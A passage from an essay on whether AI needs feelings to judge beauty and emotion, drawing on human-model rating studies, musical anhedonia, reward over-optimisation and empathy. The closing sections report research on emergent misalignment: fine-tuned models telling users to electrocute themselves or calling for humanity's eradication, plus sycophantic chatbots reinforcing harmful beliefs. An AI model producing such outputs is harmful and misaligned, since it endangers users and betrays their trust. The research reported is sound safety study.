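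Abe and colleagues looked for such differences by asking people and models similar questions about 347 everyday photographs. The human answers came from an experiment that Washizu, Abe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bodily sensations, emotions, and personality traits in the aesthetic experience of everyday photographs*. Each of 511 Japanese speakers looked at 18 of the photographs, six from each of three levels of beauty. For each photograph, they clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt a reaction, then rated beauty, valence (how pleasant it was) and arousal (how stirred up they felt) from 1 to 9. They then picked their three strongest emotions from a list of 32. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all among the leading models in June 2025.

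### How close the ratings came

The models' average beauty ratings ran almost parallel to people's. The line that fits them best is

models' mean = 0.97 × people's mean + 1.36

so a photograph that people rated two points above another got about 1.9 points more from the models. The models were also more generous. On this line, a photograph with a human average of 5 gets about 6.2, although Abe and colleagues describe the gap as 1.3 to 1.4 points.

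A slope near 1 doesn't show how widely the photographs scatter around the line, so they also measured the distances between ratings. On average, a person's rating was closest to the human mean, then to the models' mean, and furthest from another person's rating. A model doesn't need to be very accurate to come closer than another person. If people's ratings of a photograph follow a bell curve, two people are on average about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the mean, because both have their own quirks. A model could miss the mean by nine-tenths of a standard deviation every time and still be closer to a person's rating, on average, than another person's rating is.

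A more informative result is that the models' mean, despite the inflated scores, was closer to the human mean than a typical person's rating was. The choice of photographs made the task easier, though, because it is easier to tell very beautiful pictures from very plain ones than to rank several good ones.

The models also linked beauty to most of the same emotions as people did. In both, joy, admiration and satisfaction went with higher beauty ratings, and disgust, anxiety and disappointment went with lower ones. But awe and entrancement were strongly linked to beauty in the models and not significantly linked to it in people. Surprise and sympathy went with lower beauty ratings in people, but in the models they had either no link or a strong positive one.

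Abe and colleagues suggest that people experience awe as something close to fear, while writers on aesthetics discuss it as a response to beauty. A model that learned about awe from such writing would then expect awe where people don't feel it. This is plausible, but the difference could also come from the scoring. The models rated all 32 emotions, while people named only three, so someone who felt some awe at a sunset but more calm, joy and satisfaction was counted as feeling no awe. Washizu and colleagues add that everyday photographs may rarely inspire awe.

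### Where people feel beauty

The models' answers about the body were much less like people's. People linked beauty to sensation in the upper abdomen, but most of the models did not. Instead, the models' beauty ratings tended to go with less sensation in the hands and feet. People linked arousal only to the lower abdomen, while the models linked it to much of the body.

"Upper abdomen" is a misleading name for the region, because it contains the heart and lungs. Washizu and colleagues mostly call it the chest, and they connect the sensations there with gasping and a quickening heartbeat. Many people write that something was breathtaking, even if few mention feeling beauty in the upper abdomen, so it is harder to believe that the models missed the link because nobody writes about it.

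The wording of the question may have hidden associations the models had learned. People could click on the heart in a picture without naming the region, but the models had to choose among seven named parts: the head, the upper and lower abdomen, two hands and two feet. If the Japanese labels in the main comparison were like the English ones, a model that associated beauty with a racing heart had no obvious label to choose.

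The models also had to list the body parts associated with the image, which is not quite the same as reporting where one feels a reaction. A photograph of someone kneading dough is associated with hands, whatever the viewer feels. If pictures of people using their hands and feet tend to be less beautiful than landscapes, this alone could produce the negative links. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that the formats differed but call the differences slight.

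They also allow that training may have affected the answers. One of Anthropic's published principles for training Claude favours the response "least likely to imply that you have a body". Such training could change what a model reports about sensations without changing what it knows about them. The models are also old, and newer ones may answer differently. A researcher could avoid both the effect of training and the ambiguous question by asking a model to predict where *people* would click, which doesn't require it to claim sensations of its own.

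Whichever explanation is right, the models came close to people's average ratings while giving the wrong bodily pattern, so predicting those averages does not require reproducing the pattern. Bodily sensation may still affect how people judge. People may catch their breath at a mountain lake and may rate it higher as a result, but a model can learn to predict the rating without that reaction. We would expect this on the learned-prediction view.

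That shortcut should work less well when the same lake makes one person gasp and leaves another unmoved, because the picture doesn't show who gasped. The human data include 9,192 responses in which one person both rated a photograph and marked their sensations, so they could be used to test this. If the models' errors were largest for people with unusual sensations, that would be evidence that the body adds something that isn't in the picture. The published comparison of bodily patterns can't show this because it used averages for each photograph.

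### Whether text leaves out the inside of the body

Taniguchi's hypothesis is that a language model acquires a collective world model from text. Abe and colleagues argue that this works poorly for sensations inside the body. They call the missing knowledge an interoceptive world model, and think that lacking it may be a deeper cause of the difference between people and models.

Their argument starts from the fact that other people can't observe these sensations. If a child calls a red cup green, an adult can see the mistake and correct her, but no one can check her description of a flutter in her stomach that way. People may therefore use words for inner sensations less consistently than words for visible things. They also differ in how accurately they sense their own bodies, and those who believe they are sensitive are not always accurate. Even a vast amount of text might not give a reliable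 account of what people feel in their bodies.

The human results limit this argument. The clicks of 511 people formed a pattern, which would not have happened if inner sensations were too private to have any shared structure. A model could be trained on those clicks just as other models are trained on choices between pictures. Abe and colleagues propose recording bodily signals from many people, which would give models more human responses to learn from. They also suggest robots that imitate the body's internal structure, which would give a system internal states of its own to sense.

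Research on word meanings suggests the same. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared how people and language models rate concepts, and found that the models resembled people less on sensory and motor features than on others. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn by seeing, tasting and grasping.

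But further training can narrow this gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study by Wu and colleagues in which models performed substantially better after training on a portion of people's sensorimotor ratings. The models improved without a body because they had better data about people who have one, much as the model trained on Reddit votes learned preferences that stated criteria had missed.

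### What blind people know about appearance

Blind people offer a human comparison, because much of what they know about colour comes from sighted people's words. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables very accurately but did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups.

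Other research has also found broad agreement with missing detail. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people shared a great deal of knowledge but differed in the details, most of all for animals. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. People have more reason to mention that stop signs are red than to mention the colour of a particular kind of stapler.

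If taste works in the same way, a system that learned only from text should know that people love sunsets, but it should have trouble choosing between two good photographs of one. A preference model, which learns from people's choices, is more like a blind person whose sighted friends have told them the right answer for thousands of pairs of animals.

The fruit-sorting result bears on valuing rather than accuracy. The blind participants mostly knew that bananas are yellow, but they did not use colour when they chose how to group things. Similarly, a system could know which pictures people find beautiful without beauty affecting what it does when nobody asks about it.

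### Hearing an emotion without feeling it

Researchers can use music to separate recognising an emotion from feeling it. The psychologist Alf Gabrielsson distinguished the emotion that listeners perceive in a piece from the emotion they feel. *Locus of emotion influences psychophysiological reactions to music* explains that the two can match, be opposites or have no systematic relationship. A person in a good mood can hear that a song is sad and stay happy.

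Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, reviewed 19 experiments from the previous decade that compared the emotion listeners felt with the emotion they heard in the music. Listeners usually rated the felt emotion as equally strong or weaker. The gap was smaller for music they had chosen or liked. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt less tragic, more romantic and more cheerful than they thought the sad music sounded.

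So people don't read the emotion in a piece simply by checking what they feel at the time. This weakens the idea that a listener without feelings couldn't tell sad music from happy music. But the listeners in these experiments did feel something, and all of them had presumably been sad before. One could still argue that they recognise sadness in a melody because they have felt it themselves.

The distinction also affects what models learn. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* cites a finding that 75% of the relevant studies had people rate the emotion a piece expressed rather than the emotion they felt. A model trained on those ratings could correctly label the emotion a funeral march expresses and still be wrong about who would enjoy it. That error would come from the training target, and ratings of felt emotion could correct it.

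### People who get no pleasure from music

Some people hear music normally but get little or no pleasure from it, a condition called specific musical anhedonia. McGill University's *Lack of joy from music linked to brain disconnection* puts them at three to five per cent of the population. They are the closest human counterpart to a system that processes music without enjoying it.

In *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, Mas-Herrero (2014) identified healthy people who reported less pleasure from pleasant music and whose bodies did not react to it, but who responded normally to winning money. According to the review *Musical anhedonia* (Bernardini, Scarponi and colleagues, 2020), the experiment compared three groups of ten people, with low, average and high sensitivity to music as a reward, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance.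 The results were similar a year later for the 26 people who came back. The groups did not differ in how well they recognised emotions in music.

This is the most direct evidence that recognising musical emotion doesn't depend on enjoying music, but each group had only ten people. A comparison that small has about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, so it could have missed the anhedonic group being moderately worse at recognising emotion.

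A larger study, *Individual differences in music reward sensitivity influence the perception of emotions* (Fuentes-Sánchez, Pastor and colleagues, 2021), did find an effect. In it, 121 students rated the emotions conveyed by 102 excerpts of film music, and those who found music less rewarding rated the pleasant excerpts as less pleasant and less happy. But differences in reward accounted for only about 6% of the variation between students in the pleasantness ratings and 3% in the happiness ratings. The effect was also on how high the ratings were, and a student who gives every cheerful excerpt a 6 where others give it a 7 may still never mistake a cheerful excerpt for a sad one.

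People who are indifferent to music can still take largely normal pleasure in other things. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes a man called BW who scored −9 on a questionnaire about the rewards of music, on which the comparison group averaged 50. On a general questionnaire about pleasure, his answers indicated a lack of pleasure for 91% of the items about sound and 22% of the others, compared with 20% and 17% in the comparison group. In another experiment, summarised by Bernardini and colleagues, 39 people rated how much they liked 56 paintings. Those with musical anhedonia liked the paintings about as much as people with average sensitivity to music did, and their skin reacted in the same way.

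Brain scans suggest that the difference lies in how the brain's reward system responds to music. *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* (2016) compared three groups of 15 people. When listening to music, those with the condition had less activity than the others in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, but their activity there was normal when they gambled. They also had weaker coordination between this region and the part of the brain that processes sound. Similarly, *Multiple genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the genetic influences on enjoying music are largely distinct from those on perceiving it.

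People with musical anhedonia don't feel pleasure from music, and the racing heart and activity in the brain's reward system that are part of pleasure's functional role are also missing or reduced. If they recognise emotions as well as others do, then the task requires neither the feeling nor this part of its functional role. They may still respond to music in other ways, however. According to *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia*, they want to move to it as much as other people do.

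### When pleasure is dulled in general

If beauty is a kind of pleasure, people who feel little pleasure of any kind should find fewer things beautiful. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) tested this on 757 people using the 900 OASIS photographs, which Conwell and colleagues later used to test image networks. Each person rated a quarter of the photographs and then answered questions about their capacity for pleasure.

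More anhedonic participants gave lower ratings to photographs that people generally found beautiful, with a correlation of about −0.3. None of the most anhedonic participants had an average rating above the overall median, while half of the other participants did. Depression was not linked to the ratings.

The instructions explain part of this result. The researchers asked participants to rate how intensely they felt beauty, based only on their feelings, so someone who felt little would truthfully give low ratings. The researchers did not ask which photographs had the most merit or which ones other people would prefer. Participants who gave lower ratings may still have ranked the photographs in the usual order.

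Some photographs were also rated beautiful but unpleasant. A picture of a tornado averaged 5.66 out of 7 for beauty but 2.70 for pleasantness, while one of fireworks averaged 5.67 for beauty and 5.95 for pleasantness. Anyone who judged beauty by pleasantness alone would have given these two photographs very different beauty ratings. A hedonist could reply that a tornado is unpleasant but a pleasure to look at from a safe distance, and that the pleasantness scale doesn't separate the tornado's unpleasantness from the pleasure of looking at it.

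People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their feelings. In the Japanese study, how beautiful people found the photographs on average was not significantly linked to either difficulty, or to their awareness of the body's interior. People with more bodily awareness did report more sensations. In *Hearing Feelings*, Goerlich, Witteman and colleagues (2011) tested how alexithymia affects the processing of emotion, using recordings of happy and sad classical music as short as 600 milliseconds. *Beyond Face and Voice* reports that, in the behavioural results, alexithymia made no difference to how people automatically sorted the music by emotion.

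These results are reassuring about a model that can't describe its inner states, but they are weak evidence about a model that has no inner states. People with alexithymia have feelings, which might guide their judgement even if they can't name them. In Washizu and colleagues' data, those who had trouble identifying their feelings reported more arousal.

Dulled pleasure is more clearly linked to how much people care about music. Nusbaum (2015) found that people with higher levels of physical anhedonia, a reduced capacity for bodily pleasures, valued music less and liked fewer genres. Over an ordinary week, those with more anhedonia also spent less time listening to music. This fits the distinction between judging and valuing, since a person may hear everything in a song and still have little interest in playing it.

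### From recognising emotion to judging merit

Recognising an emotion is easier than judging merit. Someone can hear that a song is sad without knowing whether it is good. In the musical anhedonia studies, participants rated their own pleasure or identified emotions, but did not have to say which of two pieces was better.

The closest case is a 63-year-old professional chorus conductor whom Satoh and colleagues described in 2016. After a haemorrhage deep in his brain, he felt no emotion when he listened to music, which sounded dull to him. Bernardini and colleagues report that he still perceived music and its expression normally but that his judgement of "musical sense" was impaired. We would expect this if the feeling view were right. But he could also no longer tell chords in pure tuning from chords in the slightly different tuning of a modern piano, and he had trouble following the alto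 and tenor parts while conducting. Either problem could impair a conductor's judgement even if he still felt emotion when he listened to music.

Other patients in the same review lost their enjoyment of music without losing so much else. A 71-year-old man felt no emotion when he listened to music but could still recognise the emotion in it. A 24-year-old amateur guitarist complained that music had become flat, yet his musical examination was normal. A 43-year-old man had trouble recognising emotion in music, but he also had amusia, a disorder of musical perception. In these few cases, recognition or judgement was impaired only when some part of hearing was impaired too.

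All of these patients grew up with feelings, and at least the guitarist and the conductor had once cared enough about music to make it. Like Johnston's lecturer, they could have been relying on what they had learned while they still cared. Healthy people with musical anhedonia may have no such past, but they have been sad and happy themselves, and they have grown up among people who dance at weddings and cry at concerts. When they recognise sadness in a slow melody, they may be reminded of a sad person's voice. Their success supports the claim that a listener need not enjoy music to recognise its emotions, but it doesn't show that a system which had never felt anything would do as well.

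Failures in people would be just as hard to generalize to models. If people with musical anhedonia judged songs poorly, it might be because they had spent less time listening and so had learned less, whereas a developer can train a model on as many songs as they like.

A drug could separate feeling from judgement more cleanly, because it doesn't change a person's upbringing or years of listening. In a 2017 experiment by Mallik and colleagues, also in the review, 15 healthy adults took naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, on one day and a placebo on another. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. On naltrexone, the participants' bodies reacted less to music, and they reported less pleasure from normally pleasurable pieces.

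The experiment measured reactions, not judgements, but researchers could easily ask participants on both days which of two performances was better and which one most listeners would prefer. If naltrexone made only the answers to the first question less reliable, that would suggest people use their own pleasure to judge music but not to predict other people's taste.

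## Whether acting on people's tastes and emotions requires a system that feels

A preference model that ranks crops of a photograph only has to predict which ones people will prefer. A system that chooses what a gallery shows, or comforts someone after a death, also acts on its predictions, and its actions can change what people like and how they feel. It may therefore need to do more than predict people's past choices accurately.

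### When taste changes

In 1905 Henri Matisse, André Derain and other painters exhibited pictures in Paris with violent, unnatural colours. The critic Louis Vauxcelles compared them to wild beasts, or *fauves*, and many visitors laughed. The German Expressionists met similar hostility, which became official policy in the 1930s. Museums now treat both movements as high points of modern art. A preference model trained on visitors' choices in 1905 would have given Fauvist pictures low scores, which would have accurately reflected those visitors' tastes.

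The collector Leo Stein's reaction to Matisse's *Woman with a Hat* supports the feeling view. He later recalled that it had struck him as the nastiest smear of paint he had ever seen, but he also found it brilliant, and he and his sister Gertrude soon bought it. Stein couldn't have learned this from records of public taste, because the public still disliked such pictures. He had only his own reaction, which proved a better guide to later taste than the crowd's. On this argument, a judge with no responses of its own can only follow recorded taste, so it will always lag behind the people who change it.

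But the visitors who laughed also had feelings, and theirs were a bad guide to later taste. When many people see something new, a few usually love it. We remember the ones whose taste others came to share, but not the collectors who were just as moved by painters now forgotten. So one person's feeling is weak evidence of what others will come to like.

A system without feelings might also learn how taste changes. People tire of familiar styles, and their taste also changes for social reasons. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, points out that people dismiss pictures of ocean sunsets and sleeping babies as kitsch partly to set themselves apart from those who like them, so one group can find a picture beautiful while another finds it tasteless. A model trained on records of what people chose and when, with information about those people, could learn such patterns without feeling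 bored or embarrassed.

Predicting *which* disliked style will succeed is much harder. Suppose the public ridicules a hundred new styles and later comes to admire five of them. A model that always predicts continued rejection is right 95% of the time but misses all five. To do better, it needs an early sign that sets those five apart. One possible sign is that young painters have started to imitate the style. Anyone who watches painters can notice this, whether or not they enjoy the pictures.

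The model doesn't have to foresee a change in taste if people can correct it quickly. Suppose it predicts that visitors will prefer a picture in the new style to a conventional one 30% of the time, but the true figure has risen to 60%. An afternoon in a busy museum would yield a hundred new comparisons, enough to make the error obvious. The observed share would typically be within about five percentage points of 60%, since √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) is about 0.05.

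The model stays up to date only if people see and respond to new pictures. A gallery that chose its pictures by score would therefore have to reserve a few walls for works picked at random or by artists, even though visitors would dislike some of them.

A direct test would train a model on choices made up to a certain year, then measure how well it predicted later choices about later styles. Human critics would also have to record predictions in advance, because the feeling view implies that they should beat the model. The earlier results on unfamiliar pictures, such as the failure of a readout fitted to faces when applied to everyday photographs, don't test this because the subject matter changed rather than people's taste.

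### How optimisation breaks a score

Even if people's tastes never changed, acting on a score could make it unreliable. Suppose people's liking for a photograph depends only on its colour saturation, *s*, and equals 12*s* − *s*². Liking rises until saturation reaches 6 and then falls. The training photographs have saturations no higher than 3, and over that range liking rises by about nine points per unit of saturation, so the model learns the rule "score = 9*s*".

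| Saturation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's liking | 11 | 20 | 27 | 36 | 27 | 0 |
| Model's score | 9 | 18 | 27 | 54 | 81 | 108 |

The model ranks the training photographs perfectly. If a developer rewards an image generator for high scores, the pictures improve at first, since people prefer a saturation of 6 to one of 3. Beyond 6, people like the pictures less as the score rises. At 12, a picture scores four times as high as the best training photograph but has no appeal. The model hasn't changed, but the generator now makes pictures in a range where nobody had checked the score.

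Heylighen retells an extreme version of this problem from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine told to maximise human happiness might measure it by counting smiling faces, and then fill the universe with tiny smileys. An image preference model that favours a smile when the user has asked for an angry face makes a much milder mistake of the same kind.

A judge with feelings could also be misled by work optimised to please it. Confectioners and slot-machine designers make a living by optimising for human pleasure. If a developer trained a generator on one critic's moments of excitement, the generator would probably produce pictures that excited her but that she would regret hanging a month later.

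Still, she would be harder to fool than the model in the example. Heylighen argues that organisms have evolved many partly independent ways of telling good from bad, rather than a single number to maximise. These work over different timescales, and natural selection weeds out organisms whose values systematically mislead them. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal meant keeping many variables within acceptable limits. A viewer dazzled by the colours of the picture with a saturation of 12 may also get a headache, notice that the composition is dull, and be tired of the picture by the weekend, and any of these reactions would count against it.

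A developer could copy part of this arrangement without giving the system feelings. They could train several scoring models on different questions, ask the raters again a month later, and stop optimising when the models' scores start to disagree. People get this protection from their feelings, but it seems to come from having many regularly renewed checks, and Heylighen's argument doesn't require those checks to be felt.

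### Whether a system should match human taste

Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that we should not want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values, whereas this report has so far counted a departure from human taste as a failure. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It usually concerns morality, but she extends it to art. She uses art to support the philosopher Martin Peterson's "moderate" thesis that AI should share some human values but need not share all of them.

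In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Alice Helliwell*), Helliwell says that people are often poor judges of what is good for them. If a system fed us exactly what we think we want, we would miss the chance of another Van Gogh. She compares such a system to a sycophantic chatbot.

She also expects some misalignment regardless of what developers intend. Image classifiers can rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite, so a system that detected our love of landscapes with trees might infer that we love green. Some misalignment may be valuable. Image generators used to produce extra fingers and misplaced facial features, errors that no human artist would make, and some artists deliberately sought this weirdness. Helliwell says she can't identify the new aesthetic values AI might create, because nobody recognises them yet.

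One of the hosts suggested that innovative art may broaden our understanding of beauty, which we already valued. In that case, a fully aligned system could have produced it. Helliwell replied that a system has no access to values that people are not yet aware of and that don't show in their behaviour. This is a good reply about systems trained on people's choices, but it narrows her conclusion to the claim that we shouldn't want a perfect match with present preferences. If Hume's true judges set the standard of aesthetic value, a system that matched their verdicts might have rated Van Gogh highly from the start.

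Departing from current taste is also easy, but most departures are worthless, so someone has to find the few worth keeping. An unfeeling generator could produce strange pictures, and people's responses could determine which ones lasted. A system that tracked taste accurately would help, because it could detect when people began to like pictures they had first disliked.

Arielli also worries that matching the average could produce "artificial kitsch", and Guo and colleagues object to strict alignment with mainstream taste for similar reasons. Arielli suggests that a system may need a body and drives of its own to match human aesthetic sensitivity. But he describes the pleasure it would seek as something functional, such as having its predictions satisfied or finding a good balance between uncertainty and familiarity. If he is right, developers would have a reason to build a functional counterpart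 of aesthetic pleasure.

### When people change to suit the score

Nguyen, who compares appreciating art to playing a game, also describes a danger he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and begins to make decisions by that simpler version. For example, someone who takes up walking for their health ends up trying to raise their step count, or a scholar who wanted to understand something ends up working to get citations.

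A taste score could do the same. Imagine a photographer who likes ambiguous, slightly awkward pictures and joins a website that scores every upload. At first, the score correctly predicts 60% of the time which of her own pictures she prefers. After a year of seeing her awkward pictures score badly, she has come to prefer the kind that score well, and the score is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy rose because her taste moved towards the model's scores, although the model appears to have learned what she likes.

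This change is harder to detect than over-optimisation in a generator. People dislike the oversaturated pictures and say so when asked, but the photographer is satisfied, so a survey would not reveal a problem. Researchers would have to compare her choices with those of similar photographers who had never seen the scores, or with her own choices from before she joined.

Some evidence suggests that people revise their view of themselves to match a language model's description of them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twenty people talked for a month with a chatbot called Day. A language model then inferred their personal values from the conversations, and its answers correlated at about 0.58 with the participants' own answers to a 57-item questionnaire. Five participants preferred the model's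 portrait to their own, and some changed their view of themselves immediately after reading its reasons.

Not all of these changes were capture, since one participant realised that she had misread questions that the model had interpreted correctly. The study dealt with general values, not taste in pictures, and the reported reactions don't show whether the changes lasted. But a person who isn't sure what they like is probably at least as easy to persuade as these participants were.

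It is unclear whether a judge that feels would be safer. An admired teacher can replace a student's taste with their own, and may do so more thoroughly because the student wants their approval. A score is especially likely to take over someone's taste because it is simple, constant and always available.

### The argument that safety needs felt empathy

Some restaurants serve meals in the dark so that diners pay more attention to the food. Helliwell imagines an AI system that understands the appeal of this and devises a more powerful version, permanently damaging people's sight. Such a system might understand aesthetic experience very well, but it would show no concern for the people having it.

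Some researchers think that concern for others depends on feeling. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) summarises two versions of this argument. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano holds that human empathy and considerate behaviour depend on subjective experience, for instance because people simulate what someone else is feeling. In his view, machines without subjective experience may be "sociopaths", unable to truly understand human values. Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that preventing antisocial behaviour in AI requires a form of artificial empathy based on vulnerability, meaning the capacity to suffer.

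In this argument, sharing a feeling contributes to both competence and motivation. If I wince when a friend burns her hand, the wince helps me understand what she feels. It also makes her pain unpleasant for me, which gives me a motive to help. A system could have either the competence or the motivation without the other, so evidence of one may be weak evidence of the other.

### Competence without shared feeling

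Language models do well on tests of emotional understanding. In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a described situation is likely to feel or what would help them. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The tests have fixed answers about situations described in words, which suits systems that learn from text. A high score doesn't show that a model would notice an emotional cue nobody had described to it, such as a friend's silence at dinner.

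People also rate models' replies as empathetic. In a 2023 study led by John Ayers, health professionals evaluated answers to 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum without being told whether ChatGPT or a doctor had written each answer. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers who had little reason to write at length. The study shows that a model can write what a sympathetic doctor with plenty of time might write.

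Yun and colleagues found a similar ability when they had models answer moral and personal dilemmas in each participant's voice. On personalised questions, answers based on the participant's conversations matched the participant's values 77% of the time, compared with 25% for a version with deliberately inverted values. But some answers took the right position in the wrong tone, and one participant found them "too calculated" to sound like a person.

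These results make it hard to argue that working out what people feel, or what would comfort them, requires sharing their feelings, but they don't show that the models care. Thirteen of the twenty participants came away convinced that AI can understand human values, though participants sharply distinguished understanding values from having them.

### Motivation and the case of psychopathy

Psychopathy is the usual human example of this distinction. People with the condition can often tell what others feel well enough to charm and manipulate them, but they respond weakly to others' distress. The separation isn't perfect, since psychopathy is also associated with some difficulty recognising emotions such as fear. Even so, it supports Graziano's argument about motivation, since knowing that something hurts a person doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to stop.

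But weak empathy is only part of psychopathy. People with psychopathy also tend to be impulsive, and they want money, sex or status, which other people may stand in the way of getting. Weak empathy fails to restrain these desires, but it doesn't create them. A system with no desires to pursue at other people's expense might not need the restraint.

Heylighen, who traces values to evolution, comes close to saying this about language models. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from competition for resources under natural selection, whereas developers and users select language models for being useful. He therefore expects the models to be submissive and sycophantic. He worries that they will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions, and he cites cases in which users became psychotic or died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged them.

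A sycophantic chatbot may identify its user's feelings very accurately, but it isn't disposed to say something unwelcome when the user needs to hear it. Sharing someone's feelings doesn't reliably create that disposition either, because people who feel a friend's disappointment often lie to spare them. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for designs that persuade users through memory and personalisation, the features that make an assistant seem understanding. A human con artist with normal feelings can also persuade people by seeming to understand them.

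Fernandez and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that feeling would make AI safe. Democrats and Republicans are equally conscious but often struggle to appreciate each other's values. Doctors, nurses and therapists can become jaded after years of caring for others, and an AI therapist that really suffered with thousands of clients might too. A system that could suffer would also have its own interest to protect, which might conflict with ours. Fernandez and colleagues are not neutral, since they recommend against deliberately building conscious AI, but these objections don't depend on that recommendation.

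A good nurse treats a patient gently even when she is exhausted and feels nothing for them, because of her training, her principles and her idea of the kind of nurse she wants to be. Like Johnston's lecturer, she may owe this to what she has felt at other times, but at that moment a stable disposition protects the patient. On a functional account of valuing, a system without feelings could have such a disposition. Whether present systems have one depends on how they behave, especially in situations their training didn't cover.

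### Training a model on unpopular taste

One experiment connects a model's aesthetic preferences with its behavior. It builds on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. After researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by advising users to electrocute themselves or calling for the eradication of humanity.

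Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that models with emergent misalignment also tended to favour unpopular music, art and atmospheres. To test whether training on unpopular tastes could in turn cause misalignment, he trained GPT-4.1 on short exchanges in which a user asks an open question about taste and the model replies with an unpopular preference. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes using a language model to write such examples in five categories (visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere), in formats ranging from diary entries to interview answers, and varying how strongly the speaker feels.

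Nothing in the training data was harmful, but when Woodruff gave the trained model the questions from the original research, an average of 15.9% of its answers were misaligned. Models he trained on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Unpopular preferences had the effect even when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. He found the same pattern in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B. He concludes that the preferences' unpopularity caused the misalignment, though he used language models, not people, to check that they were unpopular.

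Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 5,000 training examples. They collected 150 answers to each of eight questions and used another model to judge them. Of the 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. They then trained the same model on 200 harmless answers that mentioned things like manure and stool samples. After that training, 47 of 1,039 coherent answers (4.5%) were misaligned.

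The difference between the two rates is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. Strange training data may therefore cause much of the misalignment, whether or not it concerns taste. But the two datasets differed greatly in size, so the comparison can't rule out an added effect from unpopularity. The rates are also uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

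Researchers disagree about why harmless preferences should affect conduct. According to one explanation, the model infers what kind of character would give the answers and then plays that character. Someone who praises ugly buildings unprompted may be a provocateur, and provocateurs say other shocking things. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans includes a case that fits this explanation. Evans's team trained a model on 90 innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, and the model began to identify as him.

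Readers of Woodruff's report suggested other explanations. The model may have learned to say unpopular things, and many harmful statements are unpopular. To test this, one reader proposed asking the trained model about unpopular but harmless views, such as the view that "follow your passion" is bad career advice. Another thought that models may represent what one ought to admire and what one ought to do in much the same way, so training that disturbs one also disturbs the other.

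Another explanation is how models learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that when researchers train a model on narrowly harmful data, behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution than behaving badly only on the task. This may not apply to taste, because Woodruff's examples contained no harmful behaviour to generalise from.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on thirteen other sets of training data and concluded that the cause remains unresolved. Their main comparison did not include Woodruff's data. Models trained on the same questions with good answers almost never misbehaved, so further training alone isn't enough to cause misbehaviour. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. Qwen's low score may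 reflect a training method that left much of its unusual architecture untouched, and part of Ministral's high score may reflect a loss of general ability.

The results weaken Heylighen's reassurance, because a model can call for people's eradication without an evolved drive to dominate. It can learn to produce such statements from text by and about people who had that drive. But the results don't support the felt-empathy argument either. The models behaved differently because one was trained on popular taste and the other on unpopular taste. They had the same architecture, and there is no reason to think that only one of them had feelings.

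The experiment also complicates plans to keep a model up to date with new art. Anyone who trained a language model in 1905 to share Leo Stein's enthusiasm for Matisse would have trained it on an unpopular aesthetic preference. The risk may be much smaller if the model learns to predict Stein's tastes instead of declaring them as its own, since it would not need to adopt his character. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests a related precaution of explicitly asking for a trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. Researchers could compare these approaches by training three copies of a model on the same preferences, one as its own opinions, one as a named collector's and one as opinions the user has requested, and asking all three the same unrelated questions.
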